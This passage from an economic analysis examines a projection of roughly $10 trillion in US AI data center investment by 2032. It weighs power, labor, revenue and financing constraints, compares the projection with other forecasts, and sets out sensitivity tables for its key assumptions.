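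Chip supply looks less likely to set the limit. BNEF estimated how much data center capacity the expected sales of AI chips would fill if nothing else held construction back. For the United States, that estimate was 63 GW more by 2033 than BNEF expects developers to build, a gap it attributed to energy constraints.

The next shortage may be of workers. Goldman Sachs' analysts concluded in February that the bottleneck was moving from generating equipment to labor, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure* (2026). In this reconstruction's steady-growth path, builders would do enough work on buildings and power systems for about 12 GW in 2025 and 59 GW in 2032, a nearly fivefold increase. Standard designs and factory-made sections could reduce the labor per gigawatt, but probably not by the four-fifths needed to offset that increase.

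### Local and state opposition

In July 2026, New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on data center development. In Janesville, Wisconsin, city officials rejected a plan to redevelop a former General Motors factory site as a data center, according to Inside Climate News. Residents object to the noise and to the demand for land, power and water, and see few permanent jobs in return. Some have elected candidates who share their view. Marc Conte, an economist at Fordham University, thinks communities are recognizing burdens that the companies ignore, and that this could delay the expansion in ways the companies did not predict.

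A pause in Texas would matter far more than one in New York. Texas had 8.9 of the 47 GW of American data center capacity at the end of 2025, according to BNEF figures in Utility Dive, and it exceeded BNEF's forecast by more than any other region. If Texas keeps the same share, it would have about 35 GW of Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW, by this report's calculation.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants to pause new data center construction in Texas, EconoTimes reported on November 11. Her campaign had earlier called for suspending approvals of new projects. Suspending approvals would not affect campuses that already have them, which are the most likely to open before 2030, but a construction pause could stop some of those too. A statewide pause would probably need the legislature's support, and developers could move some projects to other states.

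So far, opposition has stopped few projects. BNEF's Nathalie Limandibhratha counted 20 canceled data centers in 2026 as of late July, and said many more were going ahead. She considered public opposition a factor, but not yet a major one. Her count doesn't show how much capacity was canceled, and the projects on BNEF's list range from ordinary buildings to 10 GW campuses.

Delay is more common than cancellation. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (May 2026) forecasts that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. At that rate, about 25 to 30 GW of the 49.9 GW that developers have scheduled for 2026 and 2027 would open in those years. That is closer to the steady-growth path's 24.6 GW than to the early-jump path's 35.9 GW. The steady-growth path's slower start leaves more to build near 2032, when further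 delays would push more capacity past the end of the period.

### What other forecasters expect

Some forecasters project data center capacity, while others project the electricity that data centers will use. The table converts every forecast to capacity at the end of 2030, assuming that data centers draw 70 percent of their capacity on average and that the whole country uses 5,000 TWh that year. Both assumptions and all the converted figures come from this reconstruction. The range for Van Nieuwerburgh adds each of the two construction paths to the about 38.5 GW that existed at the end of 2024.

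| Forecast | Published figure for 2030 | Capacity in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | None for 2030 | 140–166 |
| BNEF, main forecast | 118 GW | 118 |
| BNEF, chip sales scenario | 42 GW above the main forecast | 160 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 11.8% of U.S. electricity (9.5–15.3%) | 96 (77–125) |
| EPRI | 380–790 TWh | 62–129 |
| S&P Global, 451 Research | 728 TWh | 119 |
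| S&P Global, as cited by BNEF | Above 180 GW | Above 180 |

The federal energy laboratory's figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, warns that announced data center capacity indicates what is in the pipeline and should not be used to forecast near-term peak demand. The 728 TWh is the base forecast in S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*. That report also lists 2025 as a forecast year, so it probably predates the estimate above 180 GW.

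Van Nieuwerburgh's range starts above BNEF's main forecast and above even the highest figures from Berkeley and EPRI. The Berkeley estimate deserves particular weight because it is based on expected shipments of IT equipment, while BNEF and Van Nieuwerburgh both start from lists of projects. It may still be low, because the Berkeley researchers estimate that data centers now use about 4.5 percent of American electricity, as Christa Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, while BNEF estimates 5.9 percent.

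S&P Global's 2030 forecast of more than 180 GW is the main estimate that supports higher spending, but it is higher partly because of what it counts. S&P Global counted 64.4 GW of grid power going to data centers in 2025, 17 GW more than BNEF's installed capacity, because it includes cryptocurrency mining and perhaps other facilities that BNEF leaves out. If the 2030 forecast includes the same 17 GW, the comparable figure is about 163 GW, near the top of Van Nieuwerburgh's range.

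Goldman Sachs is also more optimistic in the short run, expecting about 95 GW of capacity at the end of 2027, compared with 72 and 83 GW on the reconstructed paths. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the bank's warning about delays, since capacity would have to more than double in two years and developers would need to open nearly everything on the published schedule. The analysts may have already reduced that schedule to allow for late projects, though.

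BNEF forecasts 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. If capacity grows by the same amount each year in between, it will reach about 148 GW at the end of 2032, compared with 221 GW in Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario. Developers would then have added about 110 GW since the start of 2025, or 60 percent of his 183 GW. That would cost about $5.2 trillion at roughly $47 billion per gigawatt, the average price if they opened the same amount every year. This total excludes any early work on later projects.

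BNEF's figure of 207 GW for 2033 doesn't support the projection, because it comes from the chip sales scenario, which BNEF presents as an upper bound. The main forecast for 2033 is 63 GW lower, which makes it 144 GW. If that forecast counts all American data centers, BNEF expects even slower growth before 2033 than the straight line suggests.

Forecasts based on Nvidia's expected sales also suggest that less will be spent. Goldman Sachs's baseline is $765 billion in AI capital expenditure in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year, apparently by 2031. These amounts seem to be worldwide. BNEF's chip scenario places 64 percent of new capacity in the United States, and that share of $1.6 trillion is about $1.0 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection would require $1.4 trillion or $2.1 trillion in 2031, depending on the path. But Goldman's forecasts are inconsistent, since its separate estimate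 for American investment reaches about $1 trillion by 2028.

### The $3.7 trillion of revenue

Skeptics also doubt that customers will pay for so much computing. In a passage that Schneider quotes, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that the AI industry would have to earn about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to give investors the return they expect. He put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers of AI models, at around $100 billion, so that revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year to reach $3.7 trillion.

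The published inputs are enough to rebuild the requirement:

revenue = capital in service × share recovered each year ÷ cash-flow margin

$9.61 trillion × 0.1937 ÷ 0.50 ≈ $3.72 trillion

The capital in service is the value of the capacity finished by 2032. Recovering 19.37 percent of it each year gives investors their 10 percent return, before any borrowing. The margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, which is half.

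Even if investors accepted no return and wanted only their money back, the data centers would have to earn about $2.5 trillion a year (a reconstructed figure), mostly to recover the cost of the chips within six years.

The other assumptions could easily be too favorable. EconoTimes reports that the requirement rises from the October figure of $3.55 trillion to $5.38 trillion with a margin of one-third, or to $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts only three years.

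In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the venture investor David Cahn gets a comparable answer from a simpler rule. He annualizes Nvidia's expected fourth-quarter data center sales, doubles them to include everything else in a data center, and doubles them again for a 50 percent margin. By his estimate, customers must eventually pay $1.5 trillion to cover a single year's investment. Applying the second doubling to Van Nieuwerburgh's $9.61 trillion gives about $19 trillion, or $3.2 trillion a year over six years. Both methods assume a 50 percent margin, so their agreement is little evidence that that margin is right.

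PIMCO calculated that 4.9 billion users, more than half the world's population, would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year if they paid an average of $20 a month. That is a third of the annual revenue Van Nieuwerburgh's projection requires. To reach his figure, the same people would have to pay about $63 a month. Individual subscriptions are therefore very unlikely to be enough, and most of the money would have to come from businesses that save labor or sell more because of AI.

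If revenue grew at a constant rate from $100 billion in 2026, it would have to rise by about $1.7 trillion in 2032 alone. That is more than the entire global market for enterprise software, which Tunguz, another venture investor, puts at about $1.4 trillion.

The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic makes the task look somewhat harder than it is, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also sell AI, and Meta can use it to sell more advertising without reporting any AI revenue. Tunguz starts from roughly $150 billion. The 2032 deadline is also stricter than the model requires, because the $3.7 trillion applies to mature operation, and a campus that opens in December 2032 will need time to fill.

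| Revenue in 2026 | Yearly growth to reach $3.725 trillion by 2032 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 83% | 49% |
| $150 billion | 71% | 43% |

The reconstructed growth rate depends heavily on the wording. It is either 83 percent a year for six years or 43 percent a year for nine, and even the lower rate would be extraordinary for an industry of this size. But a late start raises the revenue that investors eventually need, because equipment that lasts six years and earns too little in its first three must earn more in its last three.

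Recent revenue reports do not settle whether less will be spent. Interest.co.nz relays rumors that Anthropic's annualized revenue (its latest month or quarter scaled up to a year) is around $60 billion. If the rumors are right, Anthropic alone now has 60 percent of the revenue that Van Nieuwerburgh attributed to two companies. The same article cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that paying for the expected computing will require $2 trillion of new yearly AI revenue worldwide by 2030.

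### Limits on financing

The five hyperscalers' projected capital expenditure for 2026 exceeds their operating cash flow by $93.4 billion. They could cover a shortfall of that size once or twice from savings, but the projection requires much more spending in later years.

If the companies' combined operating cash flow grew by 15 percent a year, a rate chosen for illustration, and they put all of it into American AI data centers, they would have about $1.6 trillion to spend in 2032. The steady-growth path requires $2.7 trillion that year. The early-jump path requires only $1.5 trillion in 2032, but it requires $1.2 trillion in 2027, when cash flow would be about $0.8 trillion. In reality, the companies also invest abroad and in other businesses, and they return cash to shareholders. Outside investors would have to supply a great deal of money on either path.

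OpenAI and Anthropic can't fill the gap, because they rely on the hyperscalers. In the September paper, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that the developers of the most advanced models in effect get their infrastructure through the hyperscalers' balance sheets and credit ratings. Lenders accept a long lease from Microsoft but might refuse one from a young company that needs new capital to pay its bills. If an AI developer's revenue disappointed, the hyperscaler would still owe the rent and would have good reason to sign fewer leases.

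Some current demand also depends on continued investment. Chipmakers invest in AI developers, which use the money to buy chips, and cloud companies fund startups that rent their servers, as interest.co.nz describes. These sales are real while new capital keeps coming, but they could fall together if investors became more cautious. They are therefore weaker evidence of future demand than sales to customers who pay out of their own profits.

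According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh said in the Brookings podcast that these financing structures already carry about $1.4 trillion of debt, of which banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion. Hyperion's expected income is about 1.15 times its debt payments. If income fell more than about 13 percent below that level, the project could not make those payments without help (a reconstruction). One visible failure of that kind could make lenders demand more equity or higher interest from every later project. Federal Reserve officials are also considering whether data center construction adds to inflation, Schneider reports. If they kept interest rates higher as a result, developers would pay more to borrow.

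Van Nieuwerburgh takes the construction schedule as given and asks who could finance it. The published accounts describe no step in which scarce credit reduces the number of gigawatts built. The risks he identifies in the second half of the paper are therefore reasons to doubt the $10.3 trillion total he starts from.

### Replies

Defenders of the projection can answer that Van Nieuwerburgh has already excluded 227 GW of abandoned projects and moved another 117 GW past 2032. Cancellations count against his estimate only if they exceed what he assumed. BNEF counted 20 by late July, or about 34 a year. Even if each had been a full gigawatt, it would take more than six years at that pace to remove 227 GW. The true number is higher because many proposed projects end without an announcement, but the recorded cancellations are well within his allowance.

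That answers the stories about Janesville better than it answers the shortage of power. Abandoned projects leave room for others only if there is enough electricity for those that remain. If the grid and on-site plants can support only 139 GW by 2032, well-run projects will be delayed along with bad ones, whatever share of the original list has already been abandoned.

The reply to the argument about electricity is that developers will build their own supply. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centers are "behind the meter", meaning they would get power from a plant on their own site, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Most of those plants would burn gas. A reconstruction from the paper's prices suggests that a gigawatt must bring in almost $8 billion of cash flow a year after operating costs, so opening a year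 earlier can justify building a very expensive power plant. Data center companies can also outbid most other buyers for turbines and electricians.

Developers can pay to move to the front of the queue, but adding factories and training workers takes years. The surge in turbine orders suggests that supply will eventually grow. It is much less certain that enough plants will be running by 2032, and the roughly 50 GW of on-site plants announced without a date are weak evidence that they will. If developers did build those on-site plants, spending could fall by less than capacity, because the $41 billion price appears to leave out most of the cost of new power stations.

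A different problem for skeptics who rely on outside forecasts is that the forecasts keep rising. In its April 2025 outlook, BNEF expected about 78 GW of data center demand in 2035. It raised that to 106 GW in December and to 194 GW in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Another increase of the same proportion would put BNEF's forecast well above Van Nieuwerburgh's.

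But the main reason for the July increase was that developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December, and the skeptics dispute the value of such announcements as evidence. A better argument for the projection is that developers had 47 GW in finished buildings at the end of 2025, 16 percent more than BNEF had forecast.

The defenders can cite revenue growth at the cloud companies. Tunguz reports that sales at Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses are growing by 37, 43 and 82 percent a year, and that the growth is accelerating. Only Google's rate is close to what the 2032 deadline requires, and it would have to last for six years at a company that is already large. Recent growth rates could be enough to meet the later deadline of 2035, if they last.

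Current sales also depend on high prices in a market short of computing capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh himself is cautious about assuming those prices will last once several times as much capacity is available. In a passage quoted by EconoTimes, he wrote that today's shortage can support attractive pricing but "cannot establish what pricing will look like after today’s construction pipeline opens".

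## The case that more will be spent

The $41 billion price covers a new data center, its grid connection and one set of machines. Van Nieuwerburgh applies it to a list of projects developers had announced by 2026. The total could be too low if the buildout needs investment that the price doesn't cover, or if developers build data centers not on the list.

### Power plants

Van Nieuwerburgh allows $2 billion per gigawatt for power infrastructure. He does not mention power plants among the items this covers, and the sum is too small to include them. Large gas plants alone have recently cost roughly $2 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt, not counting lines or substations.

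The estimates below assume that power plants cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt, which is consistent with the price of electricity. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported that the price of power from new plants of every kind was converging on $100 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a gigawatt of data centers that draws 70 percent of its capacity on average would spend about $613 million a year on electricity. Investors in a $2.5 billion plant would need about $290 million of that each year to earn a 10 percent return over twenty years, leaving a little over half for fuel, staff and maintenance.

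A data center that generates its own power costs more to supply because it needs spare generators for breakdowns. With 30 percent spare capacity, a margin chosen for illustration, the plant would cost about $3.3 billion per gigawatt of data center. The developer may pay for it directly, or a power company may build it and recover the cost through a long contract. For a plant on the grid, a utility or an independent power company pays first and charges customers later. Households could bear part of the cost if regulators don't set separate rates for data centers. Taxpayers also contribute. According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh said in the podcast that states subsidize data centers through tax relief and cheaper electricity, although some have begun to withdraw those benefits.

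If all 183 GW needed new gas plants, plus the 15 percent reserve that grids normally keep, the plants would cost about $530 billion at 2025 prices, or 5 percent of the $10.3 trillion. The true amount is probably lower, because the grid has unused capacity outside peak hours. According to Crux's *The trillion-dollar collision between AI and the grid*, data centers could use more than 100 GW of this capacity by shifting work to other times or regions. If 100 GW of the new data centers did this, plants for the other 83 GW would cost about $240 billion. But owners who have spent $28 billion per gigawatt on machines lose money whenever those machines sit idle, so many will resist shifting work.

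Adding utilities' spending plans to the projection would count some items twice. In a report, ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, puts the investment that the American power sector needs at about $260 billion a year and attributes 19 to 25 percent of it to data centers. That share comes to roughly $400 billion to $520 billion over eight years. ADNOC's figure covers generation, transmission and distribution, but the central case already includes $500 billion to $600 billion for substations, lines and grid connections (reconstructed from the campus prices), so only the generation part would be new. A campus with its own plant may also need a smaller grid connection, which would save part of the $2 billion per gigawatt.

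Leaving out power plants understates what the country must invest to run the new data centers. But their cost should not be added to the capital used to calculate the $3.7 trillion revenue requirement. Data centers pay for power plants through their electricity bills, which Van Nieuwerburgh's 50 percent margin already covers as an operating cost.

### Replacing chips

Replacing old chips with new ones doesn't change a data center's power capacity, so a projection that prices only added gigawatts leaves out the cost of replacements. If equipment lasts six years, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes in his revenue calculation, the machines installed in 2025 and 2026 will need replacing by 2032.

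Estimates differ on how soon owners will replace these chips. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts a GPU's physical life at seven to nine years, its usual life in company accounts at six, and the pessimists' estimate at three. Google Cloud switched off its last Nvidia P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's Azure retired the later V100 after eight years. Both kinds of chip still worked when they were retired.

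Failure rates support the longer estimates. Pessimists often quote a rate of 9 percent a year, which comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted that job 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. At Delta, a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, operators replaced only 0.36 percent of one generation of GPUs per year and 0.82 percent of the next. Those rates are imprecise because they rest on six replaced cards, but they are far below 9 percent. Delta's machines also draw less power per rack than a GB300, and nobody has yet run a GB300 for six years.

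Cloud providers' retirement dates somewhat overstate how long a typical GPU stays in service, because they mark when the last customers lost access. A provider may have removed most of its P100s years earlier.

Company accounts are a weaker guide. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes depreciation as spreading the cost of AI servers over their useful life. In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet and the GPU rental company CoreWeave used six years for servers, and Meta used five and a half. Microsoft gave a range of two to six years for computer equipment, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five. A longer period lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit, so executives have a reason to prefer one.

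With a five-year life and even installation, the calculation is simple. Developers would install 22.9 GW a year, so the machines from 2025 through 2027 would fill about 69 GW, and all of them would fall due again by 2032:

69 GW × $28 billion ≈ $1.9 trillion

This worked example is a reconstruction at 2025 prices. Its result is too high for a five-year chip life because developers opened only 8.5 GW in 2025, not 22.9 GW. The next table repeats the calculation for the two construction paths reconstructed earlier and for other chip lifetimes. The three-year row includes machines that owners would replace twice.

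| Useful life | Even installation ($ trillion) | Steady growth ($ trillion) | Early jump ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 years | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 years | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If equipment prices rose by 4 percent a year, as the central case assumes, replacement after five years would cost about $1.2 trillion on the steady-growth path and $1.6 trillion on the early-jump path. Replacement after six years would cost about $0.7 trillion on either path. These amounts exclude AI chips from before 2025, which will also wear out or become obsolete.

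The best reply is that owners do not have to replace a working chip on schedule. An old GPU is already paid for, and it is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Rents on existing GPUs were rising in 2026. Owners can also move older chips to less demanding work when new ones arrive.

However, a newer chip could do about twice as much computing with the power connection an old chip occupies. A company with an empty building and spare power will put new racks there and keep the old ones running. If it cannot get more power, it has to remove old racks before adding new ones. The electricity shortage that would limit new construction could therefore lead companies to replace chips sooner, and some of the money not spent on new campuses would go into existing ones.

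Six years is a reasonable middle estimate of how long chips last, and at that lifespan the projection omits more spending on replacing chips than on power plants. A three-year lifespan would add trillions of dollars, but the evidence for it is poor. Companies would also have to keep spending on AI after their old chips had, according to the pessimists who predict such short lifespans, stopped earning money.

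### Projects that developers have yet to announce

A list of data center campuses compiled in 2026 omits any that developers announce later, and such lists have been growing quickly. MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* quotes a December 2025 passage reporting that BloombergNEF added nearly 150 American projects to its tracker in a year and that nearly a quarter of them were larger than 500 MW, more than double the previous year's share. Developers announced roughly another 100 GW in the first half of 2026.

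If developers announced 100 GW a year in 2027 and 2028 and finished a tenth of it by the end of 2032, capacity would rise by 20 GW and spending by about $1 trillion. The tenth is an illustrative rate, well below the 35 percent that Van Nieuwerburgh applies to the existing pipeline, because later projects have less time. Even a tenth may be too high for projects announced in 2028. Hyperscalers take an average of 5.3 years from the start of planning to completion, according to BNEF, so at that pace they would need to have begun planning before the announcement to finish in time. Other developers take longer. A campus still unfinished at the end of 2032 would already have added some spending on its building and power systems.

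The list leaves out these projects, but it also includes doubtful ones. The brokerage Marex (2026) calls many announced megawatts "bragawatts", which look impressive in a press release but are slow to become working capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh discounts for this by counting only half of the capacity that has no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

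Van Nieuwerburgh expects half of the capacity without a date to be built, which is a large share for such projects. He expects developers to abandon 227 GW altogether. If all of that came from the undated group, the group would contain 454 GW, and the half he keeps would supply 227 of the 300 GW that he expects developers to finish. This is an upper limit, since some dated projects will fail too. Still, undated projects could account for most of the capacity in the scenario, and many of them are little more than an intention to build.

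These entries may serve as a rough substitute for projects that don't exist yet. A hyperscaler that needs a campus in 2031 will probably build one, whether on a site from the 2026 list or a new one. If it picks a new site, the listed project fails and total capacity stays the same. Adding unannounced projects without also lowering the completion rate would then count the same campus twice. The 20 GW in the example above would disappear if developers finished four percentage points less of the current list by 2032.

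Unannounced projects would raise total spending only if a shortage of announced projects were limiting construction. That is probably not the case, since announced projects total 527 GW and the projection includes only 183 GW. The supply of power connections, turbines and electricians is more likely to limit construction, and new announcements don't increase it. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because utilities and manufacturers will have had time to expand, but most of the extra spending would then come after 2032.

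### Refitting older data centers

Many existing data centers would need refitting before they could hold AI racks, and Van Nieuwerburgh gives no cost for that work. His scenario covers the cost of capacity that developers add, so it would normally exclude the cost of converting an existing building to AI.

A hall with 10 MW for its machines can run 1,000 to 2,000 ordinary racks, but only about 70 GB300 racks. An owner who switched to GB300 racks would have plenty of empty floor but would still have to install liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment. If this building work cost half as much as a new building, refitting 10 GW would cost about $335 billion at 2025 prices, including $280 billion for the machines. The $335 billion total is a reconstruction based on that assumed cost for the building work.

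Much of that would replace other spending. The owner would have bought new ordinary servers eventually. An old site also already has a grid connection, which may be the main attraction of a refit when a new connection takes years. A company that refits an old site because it cannot wait for a new campus may then cancel the campus. On these assumptions, replacing the campus with the refit would reduce investment by about $7.5 billion per gigawatt. Trackers may also list large refits as projects, so some may already be included in the 183 GW.

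Refits would clearly add to the total if companies wanted more AI computing than all the new sites could supply. How much they want depends on how valuable they expect it to be.

### What investment implies about expected growth

More capable AI can raise the return on further computing. When a model can do a job it used to fail at, customers have a new reason to pay for computing, and companies have a reason to build more than they now plan. The NBER working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much growth companies must already expect to justify their current spending.

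They start with the capital expenditure of the same five hyperscalers, which they estimate will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, about seven times the 2022 level. No company has issued formal guidance for 2027, so they base the estimate on signed contracts and other disclosures. For example, Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun more than doubled, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

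Next they assume that managers keep investing until the last dollar only just earns its required return. In their model, before any cost of adjusting, a company's desired capital is

K = z × [αΩ ÷ (r + δ)]^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Here z is productivity, α determines how strongly output depends on capital, r is the required return, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Ω equals 1 if companies see no chance of a further jump in productivity and is higher if they think one is possible. Desired capital is proportional to productivity. Wachter and Wachter found that AI productivity would have to jump about 2.7-fold to explain investment of $1.09 trillion in 2027. Investment temporarily rises by a larger factor than productivity because companies have to build up their capital from its old level.

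That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They then allow for a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. In the most extreme case, the extra growth reaches 58 percentage points by 2030 according to their abstract (the figure is about 40 in the introduction), and AI makes up 39 percent of the economy.

By the same formula, another 2.7-fold jump would make companies want about 2.7 times as much AI capital. No version of Van Nieuwerburgh's projection allows for demand on that scale. Limits on power would keep companies from building all that capital by 2032, so part of the extra demand would raise prices instead. A gigawatt would then cost more than the 4 percent escalator implies, perhaps closer to the higher estimates from Nvidia's Huang.

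However, the argument is close to circular as evidence that spending will exceed $10.3 trillion. Wachter and Wachter infer the expected growth from the investment, so the growth cannot independently confirm that the investment is justified. If managers are overestimating demand, or building mainly because they fear falling behind a rival, their mistake will appear in the model as a productivity boom. Estimates that start from the tasks AI can do are much lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points in total over ten years. AI has become far more capable since his 2024 paper, but Wachter and Wachter note that newer estimates of this kind are also well below theirs.

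The model also assumes that financing adjusts without friction. Yet in its own results, uncertainty about AI raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about 3 percentage points. That would make new data centers more expensive to finance, which could offset some of the increase in demand.

Even the paper's worldwide capital budgets do not put American spending above the central case. BNEF's chip scenario places 64 percent of new capacity in the United States. If the same share of the $1.09 trillion budgeted for 2027 went there, American spending that year would be about $0.70 trillion. The steady-growth path has the same amount for 2027, and the early-jump path has $1.18 trillion.

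The hyperscalers' budgets leave out spending by other builders, including xAI and the GPU rental companies CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Hyperscalers record their payments to these companies as operating expenses, so adding the builders' spending to the hyperscalers' budgets doesn't double-count it. Adding it to the $10.3 trillion would double-count it, because Van Nieuwerburgh counts capacity regardless of who owns it.

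Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that the AI industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. Assuming the same American share, worldwide spending of $2 trillion in 2029 would mean about $1.3 trillion in the United States, close to both reconstructed paths. Worldwide spending of $3 trillion would mean $1.9 trillion in the United States, over half a trillion more than the central case seems to allow for that year.

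## Which assumptions move the total most

EconoTimes calls the $10.3 trillion the paper's "central case", which suggests that Van Nieuwerburgh considered others, but the published accounts of the September paper give no high or low case for investment. In the podcast he tested different rates of GDP growth, which change investment as a share of GDP but not the dollar total.

The closest thing to a published test of the assumptions is the difference between the $10.3 trillion projection and the version nearer $9 trillion. Barber (2026), in *America's Next Great Buildout*, rightly treats this difference as a sign of how uncertain such projections are. But it can't show which assumptions matter most, because Van Nieuwerburgh changed several between September and October.

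### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and holds the others fixed. Every figure is a reconstruction. Unless a row names another path, changes in the total are calculated using the steady-growth path and the payment schedule used earlier. That path totals $10.2 trillion rather than the published $10.3 trillion, so the table adds each change to the published figure.

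| Input changed | Change ($ trillion) | New total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt costs $60 billion in 2025 | +4.8 | 15.1 |
| A gigawatt costs $50 billion in 2025 | +2.3 | 12.6 |
| A gigawatt costs $35 billion in 2025 | −1.5 | 8.8 |
| 110 GW open by 2032, with later projects cut in proportion | −4.1 | 6.2 |
| Two-year delay, starting in 2027 | −3.5 | 6.8 |
| One-year delay, starting in 2027 | −1.9 | 8.4 |
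| Costs rise 8 percent a year instead of 4 | +2.1 | 12.4 |
| Costs do not rise | −1.7 | 8.6 |
| Only buildings and power infrastructure get dearer | −1.1 | 9.2 |
| No early work on projects that open after 2032 | −1.5 | 8.8 |
| IT equipment 20 percent cheaper or dearer | ±1.2 to 1.4 | about 9.0 or 11.6 |
| Openings jump early, then level off | −1.0 | 9.3 |
| Owners replace chips after six years | +0.7 | 11.0 |
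| Buildings 20 percent cheaper or dearer | ±0.6 to 0.7 | about 9.7 or 10.9 |
| Power infrastructure costs twice as much | +0.5 to 0.6 | 10.8 to 10.9 |
| 10 GW more or less finished by 2032 | ±0.5 | 9.8 or 10.8 |
| Total includes new power plants | +0.2 to 0.5 | 10.5 to 10.8 |

The equipment row has a range because the share of spending that goes to equipment depends on when developers buy it. At the reference campus it is 68 percent:

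$10.3 trillion × 0.68 × 0.20 ≈ $1.4 trillion

If developers buy machines only in the year a campus opens, equipment comes to $6.2 trillion, and 20 percent of that is $1.2 trillion. The range in the building row also depends on when developers buy machines, and there buying them later gives the larger number.

For the two-year delay, developers open 10.8 GW in 2026 as before, then repeat that amount in 2027 and 2028 before growth resumes. Openings from 2025 through 2032 are then

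8.5 + 10.8 + 10.8 + 10.8 + 13.8 + 17.5 + 22.3 + 28.3 ≈ 123 GW

instead of 183 GW. Developers would spend $4.1 trillion on equipment and $2.6 trillion on buildings and power infrastructure, or $6.7 trillion in all. That is $3.5 trillion less than the same path without the delay.

### Capacity is less certain than price

The total is proportional to both the starting price and the amount of construction, so a 10 percent error in either changes it by about $1 trillion. The two assumptions differ in how large their errors could plausibly be.

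The $60 billion row produces the largest change in the table, but it is the least likely of the three price rows because it uses the bottom of a range that Huang has since replaced with about $50 billion. Bernstein's $35 billion figure was for an older rack. If $35 billion and $50 billion are the reasonable limits, the total is between $8.8 trillion and $12.6 trillion.

The capacity row uses BNEF's main forecast, which implies about 110 GW of additions by the end of 2032. Its $6.2 trillion total is higher than the $5.2 trillion given earlier for the same capacity because it includes early work on later projects and puts more construction in years when building costs more. A trillion dollars equals about 0.35 percentage points of GDP a year, so this change alone would lower the projection to 2.2 percent of GDP, just under the railroad average.

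Specialists have revised their forecasts of how much developers will build far more than their estimates of what it costs. Utility Dive reports that BNEF's July forecast for 2030 was 52 percent higher than the one it had published in December. Over a similar seven-month period, Bernstein raised its estimated price for a gigawatt from $35 billion to $40.5 billion, a 16 percent increase that partly reflects a newer machine.

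Small errors in the completion rate, the share of the pipeline that developers finish by 2032, also change the total substantially. Each percentage point represents 5.3 GW, or about $0.26 trillion. If developers finished 30 percent instead of 35, the total would fall by about $1.3 trillion, as much as if all IT equipment cost a fifth less. A five-point error would not be surprising, given how much of the pipeline has only been announced.

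The total also depends on whether the missing capacity is canceled or delayed. If developers abandon 10 GW that would have opened over the period, spending falls by about $0.5 trillion. If those 10 GW were due in 2032 and slip to 2033, spending through 2032 falls by only about $0.36 trillion, because the buildings still go up on nearly the same schedule.

### Delay

A delay reduces the total mainly because the projection stops at the end of 2032. Developers who finish two years late still spend the money, at higher prices, but much of it falls in 2033 and 2034. For a lender or a utility, the delay may only postpone the spending without saving anything.

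The effect of a two-year delay depends heavily on how construction is spread over the period. With steady growth, developers spend nearly half of the total in 2031 and 2032, so a late start pushes the most expensive years out of the period. With an early jump, the total is lower, at $9.2 trillion, and the same delay lowers it by a further $1.6 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh has already allowed for delay by moving 117 GW past 2032, so both results are for delays beyond those he expects.

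Goldman Sachs analysts warn of delays and cancellations, but they also think high capital spending could shorten construction to as little as one year. Faster construction would lower the projection if opening dates stayed the same, because developers would start work on the 2034 campuses in 2033 and about $0.4 trillion of building costs would fall after 2032 (a reconstruction). But some developers would use the time they saved to open sooner, and about 8 GW of extra openings would cancel the reduction.

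### Power matters through quantity

Doubling the cost of power infrastructure adds only 5 or 6 percent to the total, although electricity dominates arguments about the projection. Including new power plants adds at most another 5 percent. An electricity shortage has a far larger effect if it stops developers from building.

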